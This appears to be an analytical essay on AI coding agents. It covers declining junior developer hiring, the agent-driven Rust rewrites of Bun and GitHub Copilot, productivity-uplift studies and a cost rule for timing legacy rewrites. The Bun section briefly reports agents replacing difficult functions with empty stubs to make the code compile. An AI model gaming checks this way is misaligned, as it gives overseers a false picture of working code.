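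Press reports say employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 20%, but they disagree about when the fall began. Heute's *KI klaut jungen Programmierern die Jobs* dates it from late 2022, and International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (2026) from 2024. The starting date matters because agents that could do much of a beginner's job arrived only later. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries dashboard* notes that, with the fullest controls, the declines in AI-exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI.

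Job postings for software developers are recovering, but few are for beginners. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, found that only 4.5% of American software development postings in the first quarter of 2026 were for entry-level jobs and 69.3% were for senior ones. Software postings had risen almost 15% since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, while postings overall fell 7%. But the lab also found that senior roles made up 71% of the past year's increase, and that software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. By October the index of software postings had risen further to 78, from a low of 61 in May 2025.

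Entry-level jobs were already rare in technology, and their share of advertisements fell by only about one percentage point between 2019 and 2025, while the share of mid-level jobs fell by 7.7 points. Indeed Hiring Lab classes jobs that need two to four years' experience as mid-level, so a 25-year-old who started work at 22 would be competing for them. The Stanford figures and the advertisements may therefore reflect the same decline in jobs for young workers. Remote work, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could all have contributed.

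The newest evidence is slightly better for beginners. Gioino reports that, across all occupations, entry-level postings were about 6% below their January 2025 level in May and about 4% below it by the autumn, although senior postings were 19.2% above it. In an annual employer survey, 36% of organisations expected entry-level workers to be a larger share of new hires, up from 32% a year before, according to Higher Ed Dive's *More employers say AI is driving, not reducing, job growth*. Employers may not act on these expectations.

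Parts of both of Osmani's outcomes are happening. Demand for software work is recovering, as in the hopeful one, and companies are hiring experienced people to do it, as in the gloomy one. The outcomes combine two uncertainties, how much work there will be and who will do it, and a planner should track them separately. The monthly payroll series for young developers is a better indicator of who will do the work than any count of software jobs.

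Companies that wait for that indicator to settle may start training too late, because developers take years to gain experience. A company that wants a developer with seven years' experience in 2033 has to hire a beginner in 2026 or recruit someone trained elsewhere, which works only if enough other companies train beginners. Osmani expects a shortage of technical leaders in five to ten years if companies stop doing so. If agents take over senior work before then, the training would be partly wasted, though the beginners would have done useful work in the meantime. Some teams at the retreat were already trying an inexpensive form of training, in which a senior engineer leads the design discussion while juniors direct the agents.

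## Deciding when to rewrite old software with AI

A company that wants experienced developers in 2033 has to hire beginners now, but it may do better to wait before replacing an old program that is expensive to maintain, because next year's AI agents will probably be able to replace it for less than today's. If it waits, it has to keep the old program for another year.

The usual advice used to be never to rewrite old software. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called a rewrite "the single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". A rewrite took a team a year or more and, if all went well, gave customers the product they already had. But in 2026 several companies rewrote large programs with AI agents, and two of them published what it took.

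### Bun and GitHub Copilot

Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and they kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by releasing memory too early, twice or not at all. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and its creator says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that a rewrite by hand would have taken a small team a full year, with no bug fixes or new features in that time.

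In May 2026 Sumner set aside a week to test whether an unreleased Anthropic model could rewrite Bun in Rust, and at first he did not expect it to succeed. He spent about three hours with the model working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before having the agents work on the rest. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another made the corrections. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. For example, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get the program to compile. They stopped within hours of a change to the reviewers' rules.

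After 11 days the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on every platform, with more than a million checks on each, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. By Bun's own count, the work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he was not billed this amount, and no customer could have bought the model in May. Simon Willison calls the port "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" in *8th July 2026* (2026), which is a reason not to treat 11 days as typical.

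GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, replaced the software that runs its Copilot agents. The old version needed a separate program to run its TypeScript code, and GitHub wanted one that developers could build directly into software written in any of six languages. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the work and describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). His agents replaced one component at a time through 128 changes, and GitHub published 135 releases of the product during the work.

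| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| New code | About 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer | One lead engineer, for roughly three weeks of his time, and teammates who helped |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at public prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
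| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

GitHub advertised its Rust rewrite of the Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates connected the new code to other languages and reviewed it. He adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. The new version ran three to six times as fast as the old one in GitHub's benchmarks, and up to 21 times as fast in a mode that users still have to switch on.

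The two engineers disagreed about whether to rewrite gradually. Sumner thought that a gradual rewrite would fill Bun with temporary code. GitHub accepted that inconvenience, so it could keep releasing improvements and could have stopped halfway with a working product. A gradual rewrite is also better for someone unsure about the cost, because the cost of each component gives some idea of the cost of the next.

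Both estimates of how much work the rewrites would have taken without agents come from the people who led them, and nobody ran a comparison. Companies also have little reason to publish accounts of failed rewrites. So the two cases are good evidence that such projects are possible, but poor evidence of how much work they take on average.

### How much AI speeds up engineers

A company deciding whether to wait needs to know how fast the cost of a rewrite is falling, and the most obvious evidence is research on how much AI speeds up coding. METR ran the most careful early test in 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The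 tools are long out of date, so the 19% is now only of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because most of the later evidence is self-reported.

METR's 2026 follow-up, with newer tools, found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Suppose AI makes five developers 1.1 times as fast and five others three times as fast, an average of 2.05. If all of the first group but only one of the second took part, the measured average would be 1.42. This bias probably grows as AI improves, since more engineers will refuse to work without it. A series of such trials could therefore understate both the uplift and its growth.

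Staff surveys give much higher figures. At Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months to April 2026, before staff gave the twelvefold figure in October. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated only 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, though coding was probably speeding up more than the rest. If staff always report twice the true gain, the surveys still give the right growth rate. The gain (uplift minus one) would have grown from 0.125 to 1.5 rather than from 0.25 to 3, which is a factor of 12 either way. But if staff also became more enthusiastic over that period, the surveys exaggerate the growth too.

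The rewrites seem to show a far larger uplift, since Sumner needed 11 days for work that would have taken three engineers a year, or about 750 working days. The cost fell only about fourfold. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the work by hand would have cost $750,000, while the AI and Sumner's time came to about $176,000. Translation also suits agents unusually well, since the old program serves as the specification.

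Uplift also applies to only part of the cost. Suppose a rewrite costs $300,000, of which $100,000 is for writing the code and $200,000 is for checking it and moving users over. If agents become twice as fast and half as expensive at writing code, the total falls to $250,000, or by 17%. A company should therefore measure how much the cost of the whole job falls. It can have agents rewrite the same small component every quarter and record the price of the AI, the hours people spent on the work and the faults they found.

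### A rule for starting

Suppose that a rewrite would cost C today and that the new system would be worth h in every quarter of use, for example through fewer failures and cheaper maintenance. If the cost falls by a fraction g each quarter, waiting for one quarter saves gC and loses h. The company should start once the saving is no larger than the loss:

start when C ≤ h / g

A company can follow this rule without agreeing on when AI will reach any particular ability, as long as it regularly re-estimates the three quantities. It only has to compare starting now with starting next quarter. As C falls, each further quarter of waiting saves less while the loss from waiting stays the same, so there is no reason to wait longer once waiting one more quarter isn't worthwhile.

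The length of the rewrite doesn't matter if it is the same whenever the work starts, because a later start then delays the benefits by the same amount of time. If better agents also shorten the work, waiting loses less than h. The rule also assumes that the rewrite is worth doing at some point. A $300,000 rewrite that brings in $30,000 a quarter has to stay in use for more than ten quarters to bring in more than it costs.

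When g is larger, h / g is smaller, so a company that expects rapid progress should wait for a lower cost. Many people instead hurry because AI is improving quickly, but that makes sense only if something else, such as competitors' use of AI, raises h.

In this invented example, a rewrite costs $300,000 today and the new system would be worth $30,000 a quarter. The company doesn't know whether the cost will fall by 30% a quarter or by 5%. If it falls by 30%, the company should wait until the rewrite costs $100,000 or less (30,000 / 0.30), which happens after four quarters. If it falls by 5%, the limit is $600,000 (30,000 / 0.05), so the company should start now.

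The total cost of a plan is the price of the rewrite plus the benefits lost while waiting. After four quarters in the fast world, the rewrite costs $300,000 × 0.7^4, or about $72,000, and the company has lost $120,000 of benefits, for a total of $192,000. The table gives totals in thousands of dollars, with regret in brackets.

| Plan | Fast world | Slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
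| Start now | 300 (108) | 300 (0) | 108 |
| Wait two quarters | 207 (15) | 331 (31) | 31 |
| Wait four quarters | 192 (0) | 364 (64) | 64 |
| Wait one quarter, then decide | 192 (0) | 315 (15) | 15 |

Under the last plan, the company checks the cost again after one quarter. If the cost has dropped to $210,000, the company is in the fast world and waits another three quarters. If it has dropped only to $285,000, the company starts the rewrite, having lost $15,000 by not starting at once. The best plan that fixes the start in advance is to wait two quarters, and its largest regret is twice that of the plan that checks after one quarter.

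Waiting a quarter and then deciding is better on average than starting now if the chance of the fast world is above about 12%. People who disagree widely about AI progress may all think it is.

Sometimes the speed of progress doesn't affect the decision. If the new system were worth $90,000 a quarter or more, the company should start now whether progress is fast or slow, because even a 30% fall in the cost of the rewrite would save no more than the company would lose by waiting a quarter. If the system were worth less than $15,000 a quarter, the company should wait in either case. It needs to know how fast costs are falling only if the value lies between these two figures. A better estimate of what the old system's faults cost the company may therefore be more useful to it than an argument about AI timelines.

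### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that one quarter is enough to reveal g. If the company's cost estimates can be 20% off in either direction, it can't reliably tell a true cost of $210,000 from one of $285,000. Mistaking the slow world for the fast one and waiting out the year would cost it the full $64,000. If it mistook the fast world for the slow one, it would start at $210,000, which is $48,000 worse than the best plan. If it is wrong one time in five, its average regret in the slow world rises from $15,000 to about $25,000. That is still less than the $31,000 for waiting two quarters whatever the first quarter shows, and checking again every quarter would reduce the harm from a wrong judgment.

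Real costs can also change suddenly, rather than falling at one of two steady rates, because new models arrive every few months. Suppose the cost falls by 5% in the first quarter, so the company starts at $285,000, and then a new model halves the cost to about $142,000 in the second. Including lost benefits, the total cost is $315,000, compared with about $202,000 if the company had waited another quarter. It could not have predicted this from the first quarter's small drop. A gradual rewrite like GitHub's limits the loss, because the company would pay the new price for components it has not yet started.

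Costs can even rise. GitHub has switched from charging for each request to charging for the amount of computing used, and Uber reportedly used up its AI budget in four months, according to Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026). If the cost of the rewrite rose by 10% while the company waited a quarter, its regret would be $60,000. Waiting would then look like a mistake, but a smaller one than starting now in the fast world.

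The largest omission is the risk that the rewrite fails. Suppose an attempt costs $300,000, succeeds 60% of the time, and otherwise leaves the company with nothing, so it has to try again. The average cost of a successful rewrite is then $500,000 (300,000 / 0.6). If next quarter's agents cost 5% less and succeed 75% of the time, that average falls to $380,000, a drop of 24%. A company that tracked only the price per attempt would conclude that it was in the slow world and start now, although waiting a quarter would save it $120,000 and lose it $30,000. The C in the rule should therefore be the average cost of a successful rewrite. A trial on a small component can help estimate this cost but may underestimate it, because a component that is easy to separate is probably easier than average to rewrite.

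A rewrite can also seem to succeed and then fail in use. Bun's new version caused 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that used to work, and its developers had fixed all of them by July. One arose because the agents had translated a check almost word for word. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, but Rust removes the matching check from the version that customers receive, so Bun lost a step that kept web pages up to date during development. Another arose because an agent left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which real projects exceeded. Such faults are embarrassing for a maker of developer tools, but a bank rewriting its payment system would have to add the expected damage to C and might have to wait for agents that make far fewer mistakes.

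### Tests and specifications

Waiting for better agents can become an excuse for doing nothing. A Microsoft job advertisement set a goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in a month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a system of several million lines within months, and he worries about board members in government and finance who would love to believe it. Sumner beat the advertised pace in May, but he had unusually complete tests and a team that, like him, knew the code. A better model alone will not give these advantages to an organisation that lacks them.

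Tests let agents find their own mistakes, which reduces the work of checking. The tests have to check a program's behavior from the outside so that they still work after the language changes. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the agents could run them unchanged on the Rust version. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) reports that GitHub also ran its existing tests on each replacement component.

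Suppose that good tests in the invented example would cut the cost of the rewrite by 25%, whenever the company does it. They would save $75,000 in the slow world, where the company starts now, but only about $25,000 in the fast world, where the rewrite becomes cheap anyway. Tests that cost less than $25,000 are worth writing in either world, and the company can write them during the quarter it spends observing the cost. More expensive tests may still be justified, because they also catch faults in the old program while the company waits and make a failed rewrite less likely.

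A specification, a written account of what the program must do, covers what tests leave out. *What's in a codebase?* calls existing code "the most faithful spec of the product" because users and engineers deal with it every day. But code doesn't show which of its behaviours people rely on and which are accidents, and Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss hidden behaviour. Downie gives a good example from DasBlog, blogging software he began moving to a newer framework in 2017. Users' existing settings, designs and news feeds had to keep working, old web addresses had to lead to the right pages, and people had to be able to log in with their old passwords. A list like this would have been as useful to a team of agents as it was to him.

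Recording what engineers know about an old system is the most urgent part of the work. Agents will probably get better at reading old code, but they can't interview an engineer who has retired. As with anything that has a long lead time, a company can start early, beginning with the systems whose experts are closest to leaving. Even if it never rewrites those systems, it will have better documentation for maintaining them.

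### Choices that are hard to reverse

The rule needs one more term when a choice is hard to reverse, such as building all of a company's development around one AI supplier, because the company may learn by waiting that the choice would have been wrong. If q is the chance of learning this in the next quarter and S is the cost of undoing the choice, the company should commit once gC + qS ≤ h. In the slow world of the example, gC is $15,000 and h is $30,000. If the company has a one in ten chance of learning that the supplier is a bad choice, and switching later would cost $200,000, then gC + qS is $35,000 and the company should wait. If switching would cost $50,000, the sum is $20,000 and the company should commit.

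The company can therefore often start sooner by making it easier to change suppliers, for example by keeping its tests, specifications and instructions for agents in a form that works with any supplier's models, and by trying a second model now and then. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the model Sumner had used for Bun was unavailable for a time because of American export controls. A company relying on that model halfway through a rewrite would have had to stop or change models. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, told Observer that Copilot's customers have the advantage of "not just being locked into a single model family", though they would then depend on GitHub. Agents have also made some older commitments easier to undo. Sumner writes that until very recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language,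 and his team has now done so for less than many American technology firms pay one engineer in a year.
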